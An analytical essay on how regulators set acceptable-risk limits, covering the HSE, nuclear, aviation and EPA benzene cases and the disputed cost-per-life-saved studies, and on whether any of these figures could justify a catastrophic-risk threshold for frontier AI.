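# Whether inconsistent risk regulation leaves any basis for an AI risk limit

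## How regulators decide how much risk is acceptable

Government risk regulators decide how much danger a hazardous activity may impose on workers and the public. Regulators of nuclear power, aircraft, chemicals and workplaces have often expressed this limit as a number, such as a yearly chance of death above which a plant should not normally run. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries with artificial intelligence. It finds that in the four older industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must then show that their products are safe enough.

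For AI, the question is what probability of catastrophe should stop a company from building or releasing a system, and what could justify that figure over one ten times higher or lower. Such catastrophes include a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help, and AI systems escaping human control. A company cannot avoid the question by declining to name a number, because it necessarily accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Their paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gives the example of a release that raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor will obtain a biological weapon. Instead of setting probability limits, most AI companies have so far set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and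 colleagues, 2026) describes these thresholds as a proxy that does not directly express the likelihood and severity of harm.

### Basic terms

Most safety regulators define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose a chemical plant stands beside a district of 5,000 people, and engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a toxic release that would kill 50 of them. The likelihood and the death toll together describe the risk, and several other measures can be calculated from them.

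Individual risk is the chance that a hazard kills a given person in a year. In this district, the yearly chance of a release is 1 in 1,000 and a release would kill 50 of the 5,000 residents, so a resident's individual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. Regulators usually calculate individual risk for a hypothetical person with unusually high exposure, such as someone who lives on the site boundary.

Societal risk is the chance that one event kills many people, usually stated for each number of deaths. In this example, it is 1 in 1,000 a year for 50 deaths. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. That gives 0.05 deaths a year, or one every 20 years on average.

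Risk tolerance is the level of risk, stated as probability and severity, that a decision-maker is prepared to accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, set out several such levels in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001. HSE considers the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The estimated frequency for the plant in the example is five times that limit. Yet each resident's individual risk is a tenth of HSE's limit for members of the public, which is 1 in 10,000 a year, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk would let the plant run.

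Implied tolerance is the level of risk a rule leaves in place, whether or not anyone chose that level. If the authorities let the plant keep operating unchanged, their implied tolerance is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 50 deaths, whatever their published criteria.

These measures diverge most for a hazard that could kill everyone at once. A 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of human extinction gives each person the same yearly risk of death, which HSE regards as very low. Among 8 billion people, it also means 8,000 expected deaths a year.

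AI developers often also measure marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. If a new model raises the yearly chance of some attack from 1% to 1.1%, its marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. The next model may add another 0.1 points to a baseline that is now 1.1%. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise this way without anyone detecting it.

### Three forms of rule

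HSE sorts the criteria that regulators use into three pure types, and describes a weakness in each.

An absolute limit is a level of risk that nobody may exceed, whatever the benefit of the activity or the cost of making it safer. HSE traces it to the idea that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Critics argue that, in practice, regulators who apply such limits often work from unrealistic worst cases, and so overestimate the risk, alarm the public and require disproportionately expensive safety measures.

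In a cost-benefit analysis, the regulator assesses each safety measure separately. It puts a money value on the harm the measure would prevent and requires the measure if that value exceeds the cost. This procedure sets no upper limit on risk, so a large risk can remain if removing it costs too much. HSE objects that society regards some risks as unacceptable because harm is too likely, or because the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". The second reason matters for AI because the worst outcomes may also be improbable.

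A duty to do what is practicable does not set a level of acceptable risk. In its pure form, it requires state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances, which HSE calls unrealistic. Furniture makers, for example, would have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. British law requires only that companies bring risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means they must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

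Regulators usually mix these forms. HSE divides risk into three bands. In the top band, it treats risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional cases. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, calls for reducing risks in this band "almost irrespective of cost". In the middle band, a company may run the risk if it has met the ALARP duty. In the bottom band, HSE does not usually press for more, although the legal duty continues. The middle band is called "tolerable", which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) distinguishes from "acceptable". ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it as it stands.

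### Three existing limits

US rules require that any catastrophic failure condition in a large aeroplane be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight-hour for each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives such a figure by taking a target of less than one accident in 10 million flight-hours and dividing it by 100, the number of failure conditions it assumes could each cause a fatal accident in a typical large aircraft. The figure therefore depends on a round-number guess at how many ways an aircraft can fail. The FAA treats it as a guideline, and meeting it is not enough for a design to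 pass. For instance, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, and designers must assume that single failures will happen, however improbable.

For nuclear sites, ONR uses two figures for the yearly risk that an accident kills a person living nearby. Above 1 in 10,000 the risk is unacceptable, and below 1 in 1 million it is broadly acceptable. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the corresponding figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. These figures are policy guidance for inspectors rather than absolute limits, although Parliament has made some radiation dose limits law. ONR may let a site above the upper figure keep operating if the operator can show that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term. ONR has little choice with some stores of nuclear material, because shutting them down would not reduce the risk.

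In 1987 a federal court told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set its standards for airborne carcinogens in two steps. The agency first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable on health grounds alone, and could consider cost only afterwards, when it set a standard with an "ample margin of safety". Under its benzene rule, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), the EPA presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person, and then tries to bring as many people as possible down to 1 in 1,000,000. The most exposed person is a hypothetical one who breathes the highest modelled concentration around the clock for 70 years. The EPA declined to treat 1 in 10,000 as a rigid line, and BNA Daily Environment Report's *Residual Risk Standards* (2005) reported that the agency intended to use the same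 method in later standards.

The US EPA's figure and the British figure are both 1 in 10,000, but the EPA's is the lifetime risk of getting cancer, while the British one is the annual risk of death. Spread over 70 years, the EPA's figure comes to about 1 in 700,000 a year.

Koessler and colleagues identify three main ways regulators arrive at such numbers: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators appear to have copied other industries, and few have carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. HSE defends its figure of 1 in 1,000,000 by comparing it with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Its figure for accidents with 50 deaths comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Officials studied them, Parliament discussed the findings, and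 after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

The EPA surveyed common hazards and found lifetime risks of early death from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10 million. It concluded that no single factor could define an acceptable risk, and cited the fact that 1 in 10,000 fell within this range as support for that figure. This is weak support, because the range spans a factor of a million and would have included almost any number the agency chose.

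### Calculating what a rule implies

Many decisions don't state a risk tolerance or a price for a life, but an outsider can often work out both. For example, one part of the benzene rule concerned vents at plants that make the industrial chemicals ethylbenzene and styrene. State rules had already cut benzene emissions from these vents by 98% or more, and the EPA decided to require nothing further.

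The implied tolerance is the risk that this decision left in place. By the EPA's estimate, the most exposed person still faced a lifetime cancer risk of 2 in 100,000, or about 1 in 3.5 million a year. The vents would cause 0.003 cancer cases a year nationwide, or roughly one every 300 years. The risk to the most exposed person is one-fifth of the agency's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, and the true risk is probably lower because the EPA describes such estimates as upper bounds.

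Cost per life saved is the cost of a rule divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent. Further controls on the vents would have cost about $0.2 million a year in 1982 dollars and reduced the risk by less than 1%. Taking the full 1%:

- cases prevented: 1% of 0.003 = 0.00003 a year
- cost per case: $200,000 ÷ 0.00003 = about $6.7 billion

The real figure would be higher because the reduction was smaller than 1%. If some patients survive their cancer, the cost per life saved is higher still.

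We can infer from a refusal of this kind only that the EPA would not spend $6.7 billion to prevent one case. To estimate how much it would spend, we also need to look at the measures it adopted. In the same rule, it ordered controls on benzene storage tanks that cut the most exposed person's lifetime risk from between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000. If a regulator is consistent, the price it implicitly puts on a life lies between the cost per life saved of the most expensive measure it adopts and that of the cheapest one it refuses. An inconsistent regulator has no such price, because it has adopted some measures that cost more per life saved than others it refused.

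### The value of a statistical life

Whether a given cost per life saved is too high depends on what people would pay for safety. Economists express this as the value of a statistical life, which is the total a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life in that group is therefore £1 million.

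Nobody in the group has priced the life of a known person. HSE uses a "value for preventing a fatality", which it stresses is neither the value society would put on a real person's life nor the right compensation for losing one. In 2001 it used about £1 million, taken from the government's appraisal of new road schemes, and considered higher values appropriate for risks that people especially dislike.

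Under a strict balance of costs and benefits, a regulator adopts a measure if its cost per life saved is below the value of a statistical life and otherwise rejects it. The extra vent controls would cost thousands of times more per life saved than any value near HSE's. HSE applies the test less strictly because it also considers public concern, and it accepts that the cost of preventing a death may reasonably be very different from the value it uses in its analyses. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay. The historic death rate in such activities was low, but after a public consultation the government required commercial providers to obtain licences, a form of control it normally keeps for hazards such as explosives and nuclear installations.

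### Possible bases for an AI limit

Existing limits, and the sums that regulators spend to meet them, differ widely from one hazard to another. If those differences are accidents of statute and politics, it is unclear why any of the figures should show how much catastrophic risk from AI to accept. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set a limit, but regulators would still need a reason to choose one level over another. The question is whether anything can serve as an anchor, meaning a figure or principle that justifies setting the AI limit at one level and not another. There are seven main candidates:

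- Equal cost per life saved: society would spend as much to prevent an expected death from AI as it spends to prevent one from any other hazard.
- The strictest existing regime: AI developers would have to meet the most demanding standard that any hazardous industry already faces.
- Duties to future generations: the limit would reflect what people alive today owe to those who would never live if humanity died out.
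- Decision analysis: analysts would assign probabilities and values to the possible outcomes of building a system, and derive from them the highest risk worth taking.
- A precautionary ceiling: governments would impose an absolute limit or a ban because the harm is so grave and irreversible, without a full comparison of costs and benefits.
- Reasonable practicability: developers would have to keep reducing risk until the next reduction cost grossly more than it was worth.
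- Public deliberation: members of the public would hear the evidence, argue it through and choose the level themselves.

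## How far existing limits disagree, and why

The evidence that risk regulation is inconsistent comes largely from two American studies. *A Review of the Record* (Morrall, 1986) compared 44 federal rules meant to prevent deaths. Morrall, then an economist at the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews new regulations, believed the list covered essentially every such rule with reasonably complete figures for risks, costs and benefits. Agencies had adopted 26 of the rules, rejected eight and were still considering ten.

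Morrall started from the agencies' own forecasts, subtracted monetary benefits such as avoided property damage from each rule's cost, and counted 50 avoided hospital stays or two avoided permanent disabilities as one life saved. In 1984 dollars, the cost per life saved ranged from about $100,000, for car steering columns that collapse in a crash, to $72 billion, for a proposed limit on workers' exposure to formaldehyde. The median was $2 million for adopted rules and $289 million for rejected ones.

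The most striking gap was between safety rules, which address accidents, and cancer rules. Among adopted and proposed rules, the median safety rule cost $500,000 per life saved and the median cancer rule cost $37.6 million, 75 times as much. At those prices, $1 billion would save 2,000 lives through safety rules and 27 through cancer rules. The gap also appeared within the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates both kinds of hazard in workplaces. Its most expensive safety rule cost less per life saved than its cheapest cancer rule.

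In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) compared 587 measures from published economic analyses, including non-regulatory ones such as vaccinations and medical advice to stop smoking. They revised the estimates where they could to fit common definitions. They calculated the cost per year of life saved, so preventing a child's death counts for more than preventing an old person's. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

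### Discounting future deaths

Morrall changed many of the agencies' figures. Where an agency had relied on the highest of several risk estimates, he substituted a middle or more reliable one, and in 12 cases he took an estimate from published research. He often cut the assumed effectiveness of safety rules from 100% to about 50%. He also discounted costs and lives by 10% a year, so preventing a death in the future counted for less than preventing one immediately.

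In a 1998 article, Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, examined the records behind Morrall's table. According to Donohue's critical reply, *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, she found that Morrall's estimates were consistently less favourable to the rules than the agencies' own, that he had not always documented his figures, and that several of the worst-performing rules had never taken effect. Donohue reports that Morrall had judged 22 of the 44 rules too expensive for the lives they saved. Heinzerling's corrections cut that number to 11 before she removed the discount, and to two afterwards.

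Discounting has this effect because cancer usually appears decades after exposure. Suppose a rule costs $10 million today and prevents one death from cancer 30 years from now. Without discounting, it costs $10 million per life saved. At 10% a year, the future death counts as 1 ÷ 1.10³⁰, or 0.057 of a death today, and the cost per life saved becomes $10 million ÷ 0.057, or about $174 million. A rule that prevents a fatal fall this year keeps its original figure. In general, discounting multiplies the cost by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the yearly rate and t is the number of years until the death:

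| Years until death | At 3% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 6.7 times |
| 30 | 2.4 times | 4.3 times | 17 times |
| 40 | 3.3 times | 7.0 times | 45 times |

Morrall's table shows a 75-fold gap between cancer and safety rules. If every cancer death in the table came 30 years after the spending, the gap would shrink to about 19-fold at a 5% discount rate and to about fourfold with no discounting. The real delays vary, so these figures are only illustrative, but much of the gap evidently depends on the choice of discount rate.

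Morrall defended discounting lives as well as costs because otherwise a rule that saves 100 lives in ten years looks better than an equally expensive rule that saves 99 lives now. Tengs argued that without discounting nobody would spend money on saving lives, because the same money could earn interest and save more lives later. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, called this argument specious because it holds only if saving a life later will cost no more and still be possible. Today's exposure to a carcinogen, for example, cannot be undone in 30 years. She added that at the 5% rate Tengs used, the deaths of a billion people 500 years from now count for less than one death today.

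They also disagree about when the benefit arrives. Heinzerling dates it from when exposure falls, which is usually when the company pays, so she sees nothing to discount. Morrall and Tengs date it from when the death would otherwise have occurred. Donohue argues that a 10% discount rate is too high and a zero rate is wrong, and that analysts should use a reasonable positive rate or show results for several. Donohue's approach seems the fairest way to read the tables, though it leaves the size of the cancer gap uncertain by a factor of several.

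### Measures that nobody adopted

Tengs and the risk analyst John Graham later estimated from 185 measures that redirecting money could save about 60,000 more American lives a year. Heinzerling found that 90 of those measures were environmental and that the EPA had put only 11 of the 90 into effect. In the larger 1995 list, nine of the ten most expensive measures were controls on toxic substances, and no agency had implemented any of the nine. No agency had even proposed the most expensive one, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved.

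She also found the same measure listed more than once at very different costs. One estimate for controlling arsenic from glass plants was $2.3 million per year of life saved, and another was $51 million. For a ban on a type of foam insulation, the two estimates were $11,000 and $220,000. Both pairs differ by a factor of about 20, so a gap of that size between two different measures may come entirely from differences between analysts.

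Tengs answered these criticisms, and Heinzerling (2002) responded in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*. Tengs said that experts had told the researchers some firms used the unadopted controls voluntarily. Heinzerling doubted that firms would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life saved, and complained that Tengs had not identified which controls the experts meant. Tengs also argued that safety and medical measures have uncounted benefits too, so the comparison need not be biased against environmental rules. Heinzerling agreed that these measures have uncounted benefits, but replied that pollution controls, unlike helmet laws, nearly always protect ecosystems as well as people.

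Heinzerling objected to Tengs and Graham treating the cost of unadopted measures as money already being spent, not to their studying such measures. The highest figures in both tables are mostly costs that regulators declined to impose, so they are poor evidence of what regulators will accept.

### What spread survives

Morrall's expanded 2003 table listed 76 US regulations, at costs from $100,000 to over $1 billion per life saved, according to The Life You Can Save's *How Much Are We Willing to Spend to Save a Life*. Thomas (2012), in *Regressive Effects of Regulation*, cites the table's figure of $89 million per life saved for OSHA's 1986 asbestos rule, which saved an estimated 74 lives a year. The most expensive entries included rules on formaldehyde and on the land disposal of waste, which had both been only proposals in 1986. So the range was still very wide after Heinzerling's critique.

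Figures in the billions can still be misleading, because a rule that prevents almost no deaths has an enormous cost per life saved even if its total cost is small. The benzene vent controls described earlier would have cost about $6.7 billion per cancer case prevented, but only $200,000 a year in total. Rules like these waste some money, but they are weak evidence of how much danger a regulator tolerates from hazards that kill many people.

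Among the 26 adopted rules, the spread is smaller. Morrall set aside the most expensive one, a Food and Drug Administration ban on a cattle-feed hormone, and found that OSHA's arsenic standard cost nearly 1,000 times as much per life saved as the steering column rule. Under the same assumption of a 30-year delay, that ratio falls to about 250 at a 5% discount rate and just under 60 with no discounting. The 17 safety rules involve no such delay, and they all cost between about $100,000 and $2.8 million per life saved, a range of less than 30-fold.

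Even these ratios do not prove that regulators contradicted themselves. An agency that adopts a cheap rule may have been willing to pay more, so the rule's cost per life saved shows only the minimum value the agency placed on a life. ACUS's *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a study for the US government's adviser on administrative procedure, reasoned that adopting one consumer safety rule implied a value of life of "no less than $70,000". In Morrall's table, every rejected rule cost more per life saved than every adopted one, so the regulators pass the test of consistency described earlier. Heinzerling found something similar in the data from Tengs and Graham, where the EPA had already implemented most of the toxic-substance controls that looked worth their cost.

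This defence of the regulators is weaker than it may look, because all eight rejected rules concerned cancer. The table therefore can't show whether safety agencies turned down measures at, say, $5 million per life saved while other agencies paid $50 million. Morrall's figures are also averages for whole rules. OSHA expected its proposed grain dust rule to save lives mostly at large export elevators, but most of the cost fell on small country ones. The average looked reasonable, but the part of the rule covering small elevators was expensive for each life it saved. Adopted rules still differ by tens to hundreds of times in cost per life saved, and there is strong but incomplete evidence that some agencies would pay much more than others.

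### Why the figures differ

Existing limits differ partly because some risks cost more to control than others. Morrall observed that a government may sensibly regulate bee stings before heart attacks if it can prevent stings cheaply. Even an agency that was willing to spend the same amount to save a life in every industry would leave more risk where safety is expensive. This is a good reason for risk limits to differ, but not for spending more to save one more life in one industry than in another.

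Differences in consent may also justify different limits. Morrall put the yearly risk of death at about 1 in 2,300 for hang-glider pilots and 1 in 20,000 for factory workers, yet few people would want hang-gliding made as safe as factory work, because pilots choose the danger and enjoy the flight. Stricter protection is easy to defend for people living beside a chemical plant, who may not have agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it. Consent explains less of the gap inside OSHA, because its safety and cancer rules both protect people at work. Workers can usually judge the danger of a fall better than that of an invisible carcinogen. That is some reason for stricter cancer rules, but it hardly justifies a gap as wide as the one Morrall found.

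He thought the main cause was the law. US safety statutes generally require rules to be "reasonable" or "practicable", which lets an agency weigh costs against benefits. Many health statutes require absolute or nearly absolute protection. Other laws require the best available technology, so the cost per life saved depends on the price of the equipment and the number of people nearby. A remote plant may have to install the same filter as one in a city. Viscusi, an economist who reviewed US safety and environmental regulation, likewise blames restrictive statutes for an "inordinately high cost per life saved".

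Benzene storage tanks show how much the legal test can matter. In 1984 the EPA rejected controls on them that, by Morrall's estimate, would have cost more per life saved than any of the 26 adopted rules. After the 1987 court ruling that put health before cost, the agency ordered controls on such tanks in its 1989 benzene rule. The two sets of controls may have differed in detail, but they addressed the same hazard. Before the ruling, the agency had apparently weighed costs even though the Clean Air Act forbade it. Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) reports research by the economists Maureen Cropper and George Van Houtven, who found that the EPA's rules in that period cost about $15 million per life saved.

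Legislatures can also order a particular measure. Congress required a federal standard to stop drivers reversing over children, and regulators proposed rear-view cameras in all new cars. Thomas puts the cost at roughly $24 million per life saved, about four times the value the Department of Transportation then used. A legislature may have good reasons for such choices, such as regarding clean air as a right or wanting to protect small children from their own parents' cars at almost any price. But the statute itself isn't such a reason, so following it explains an agency's figure but doesn't justify it.

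Some of the variation comes from estimation. ACUS reports that when analysts calculated the value of life implied by a proposed nuclear safety criterion of $1,000 for each unit of radiation dose avoided across a population, their answers ranged from $4 million to $100 million, depending on their assumptions. Morrall believed that agencies routinely overestimated cancer risks, but Heinzerling pointed out that many of the underlying studies covered only white male workers, who may be less vulnerable than children or the sick. Errors in either direction don't justify tolerating more danger from one hazard than another. A deliberately cautious estimate, however, amounts to choosing a stricter limit without saying so.

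Rules written at different times differ for reasons that are partly defensible. Richer societies can afford to pay more for safety, and in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) the official value of a statistical life rises from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 as prices and incomes grow. Political programmes also change. From 1981 President Reagan required agencies, where the law allowed, to issue rules only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Among the rules in Morrall's sample, the variance in cost per life saved was a third as large after this change as before it. Neither reason justifies an old figure that remains only because nobody has reopened the rule.

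Lobbying is the hardest cause to measure because, when it succeeds, it often produces a statute or a technical assumption, and its effects are then hard to separate from those of the other causes. Thomas argues that much regulation benefits organised groups, and a company may also press for a weaker rule to avoid expense. Unlike differences in consent or the cost of control, lobbying gives people outside the bargain no reason to accept the resulting rule.

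### Official values in 2026

Two US agencies changed how they value avoided deaths in early 2026. One of them, the EPA, had for years put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses its rules would prevent by reducing fine particles (soot) and ozone. It stopped in January with its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026). The accompanying rule weakened pollution limits for power plant turbines that burn fossil fuels, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

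The EPA explained that its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency was still considering the effects on health and would put a value on them again once it trusted the modelling. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, objected that the agency was attacking peer-reviewed methods it had used for decades. Uncertainty about the number of deaths is a good reason to publish a range. Leaving the deaths out of the dollar comparison gives them a value of zero there, while the industry's costs still count in full.

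The omitted sums can be very large. Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell estimated in *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (Resources for the Future, November 2026) that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion of harm through air pollution, on top of climate damage.

In February the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance issued less than two years earlier. The guidance had told analysts to test their results with a child's life valued at $26 million, twice the figure for an adult. The commission objected (Federal Register, 2026) that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday and that the evidence came from only a handful of surveys, including some of parents in Milan and Orlando. Economists had made both criticisms when the commission proposed the guidance in 2023, so the reversal had a technical basis. But the commission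 also cited a 2025 presidential order that bound it to White House guidance it had said in 2024 did not apply to it. Political resistance has blocked age adjustments before. In 2003 the EPA gave a lower value to the lives of people over 65, and agencies stopped doing so after a public outcry.

The Department of Transportation, by contrast, still sets its value of a statistical life by the method it adopted in 2013. That value changes with prices and incomes, and it did not fall when the government began cutting regulation. The EPA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission changed which deaths they value in dollars and whether a child's death counts for more than an adult's, but they did not change the standard value for an adult.

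## The argument that no existing limit can justify one for AI

A sceptic can set out the case against borrowing an AI limit from another industry in four steps:

1. Existing rules differ widely in their implied tolerance, the level of risk they leave in place.
2. The differences do not follow features that matter morally, such as whether people consent to a risk or gain from it.
3. A figure that is arbitrary where it applies gives no reason to apply it elsewhere.
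4. So no existing figure can justify a limit for AI.

The conclusion could mean that no single number from another industry can serve as the AI limit, or, more strongly, that there is no basis for any AI limit and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe is as defensible as 1 in a million. Even if all three premises are true, they support only the weaker conclusion. An AI limit might rest on something other than a borrowed figure, such as duties to future generations. Several existing figures might also together support a limit that none of them could support alone.

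### Accepted risk as a guide to acceptable risk

The sceptic argues against the view that the risks people already live with show which risks are acceptable. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr gave this view a mathematical form in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He reasoned that society had reached acceptable balances between benefit and accidental death "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps", so accident statistics should reveal those balances.

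Starr compared the death rate from each activity with its benefit in dollars per person. He reported that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, that are about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, such as those from the electricity supply. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People appeared to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. If these patterns held, a regulator could calculate a limit for a new technology from its benefits and whether people could avoid it.

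Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the calculations with Starr's data and got different results. Part of the evidence for the cube rule came from mining, where accident rates rose with roughly the third power of wages. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work rather than the danger. After Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay.

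In Otway and Cohen's best-fitting curve for voluntary activities in general, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary activities the power was about six, but Starr had only four data points. One of them, natural hazards, had no benefit figure, so Starr had placed it arbitrarily, and Otway and Cohen left it out. Their two curves crossed, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks was not a constant factor of 1,000.

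The benefit figures were just as unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the combined output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries was only about $100 per person. Under the cube rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000. Estimates of AI's future benefits could easily differ tenfold too.

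The disease yardstick relied on trends such as the spread of car travel, which became almost universal in the United States as its death rate fell towards the death rate from disease. Starr thought this probably showed a real judgement by society about acceptable risk. But while car travel grew about sevenfold, incomes after tax and inflation grew about fourfold, and many people may have started driving simply because they could afford to.

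Starr attached caveats to his results and recognised that authorities or dogma can influence which involuntary risks the public accepts. Otway and Cohen were mainly concerned that others had begun to treat his equations as laws of human behaviour.

In their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues called Starr's method a form of "bootstrapping", their term for methods that take existing arrangements as the standard for new ones. Other forms infer a standard from past laws or from the natural background level of a hazard. HSE's use of Canvey Island to set a limit for other sites is a clear example of bootstrapping.

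Fischhoff and his co-authors objected that bootstrapping favours the status quo and can turn past mistakes and injustices into future standards. People may have put up with a danger because they did not know about it or could not afford to avoid it. Past choices are also weak evidence of whether a safer alternative is available now.

In a later article, *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) added that people choose between courses of action, each with its own risks and benefits, rather than accepting risks in isolation. A driver may take a risk to overtake a slow car, and on another night wait until well after the bars close before driving home. Neither choice reveals a general level of risk that the driver finds acceptable.

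Starr's appeal to trial and error is especially weak for AI catastrophes. Car accidents happen every day, so governments can see when a road is too dangerous and improve it. Society cannot correct its tolerance for the risk of human extinction after an extinction, and there are no past cases from which to infer how much of that risk people accept.

### How much of the disagreement is real

Existing risk limits can look further apart than they are because they cover different things. The American aviation limit of 1 in a billion covers one type of failure during one hour of flight, while the British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 covers everything an accident at the plant could do to a person over a year. The factor of 100,000 between them is therefore not a like-for-like comparison. Suppose airliners only just met the overall target of one accident in 10 million flight-hours, and every accident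 killed the crew. A pilot who flew 1,000 hours a year would then face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the same as the nuclear limit.

Morrall's table of regulations is also only indirect evidence for the first premise, because it shows each rule's cost per life saved, not the risk left under it. Still, real differences in risk remain after allowing for units. In 1999–2000, according to HSE, about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, compared with 1 in 390,000 in services. That is a 30-fold difference in implied tolerance under the same general safety law.

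Many of these differences have good reasons, which weakens the second premise. Farm work is harder to make safe than office work. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new homes costs little, whereas reducing the risk to existing homes can be expensive. US oil and gas facilities must also meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable.

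Fischhoff argued that uniform limits would be worse than varied ones. If the EPA's survey had found agencies making the same demands of every technology, he wrote, that would have been "a serious indictment" of the system. A single limit makes sense only if regulators have decided to ignore everything else about a technology, including its benefits. A standard based only on risk treats the two people in his example alike: a worker who chooses to live by a factory gate for the cheap housing and short commute, and a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory opened next door.

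Some of the variation is harder to defend. In *Risk Within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argued that society overreacts to some risks and "virtually ignore[s] others". In their view, too much effort goes into unlikely but vivid dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and too little into car accidents and poor diet. They also thought people gave too much weight to hard-to-estimate risks from frontier technologies. If they were right, an AI limit copied from the regulation of another new technology could repeat that overreaction.

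Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, questioned the charge that extra caution about rare disasters is irrational. Such caution might be reasonable if a disaster does harm that the same number of scattered deaths would not, for example by destroying a town and leaving nobody to rebuild it.

The second premise is therefore too sweeping, but the sceptic needs only a weaker version. Consent and the cost of control do not explain all the variation, as the gap between OSHA's safety and cancer rules suggests. An outsider usually cannot tell how much of a single figure reflects good reasons and how much is an accident of history. Even a well-reasoned figure may depend on facts about its own industry, such as how cheaply a town can build houses elsewhere.

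### Arbitrary numbers with authority

Speed limits are the obvious challenge to the third premise. No argument shows that a street should have a limit of 30 miles an hour instead of 29 or 31, and either of those would work equally well. Drivers should still obey the 30 limit, because a legitimate authority chose it and everyone is safer if all drivers follow the same limit.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a number fixed in advance can also prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. Without one, a company that has already spent heavily on a new model may find reasons to accept whatever risk its tests reveal.

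British safety limits have some of this authority. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE later wrote that the boundaries between its bands of risk resulted from much deliberation and negotiation, and that its limits on individual risk reflected international agreements.

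This kind of authority does not transfer easily to another subject. A 30-mile-an-hour limit on a street gives no reason to limit trains to the same speed. HSE warns that its criterion for accidents with 50 or more deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium. If the criterion may not hold for a stadium in the same country, it can hardly settle the limit for AI. HSE adds that what is tolerable varies between societies, and between peace and war.

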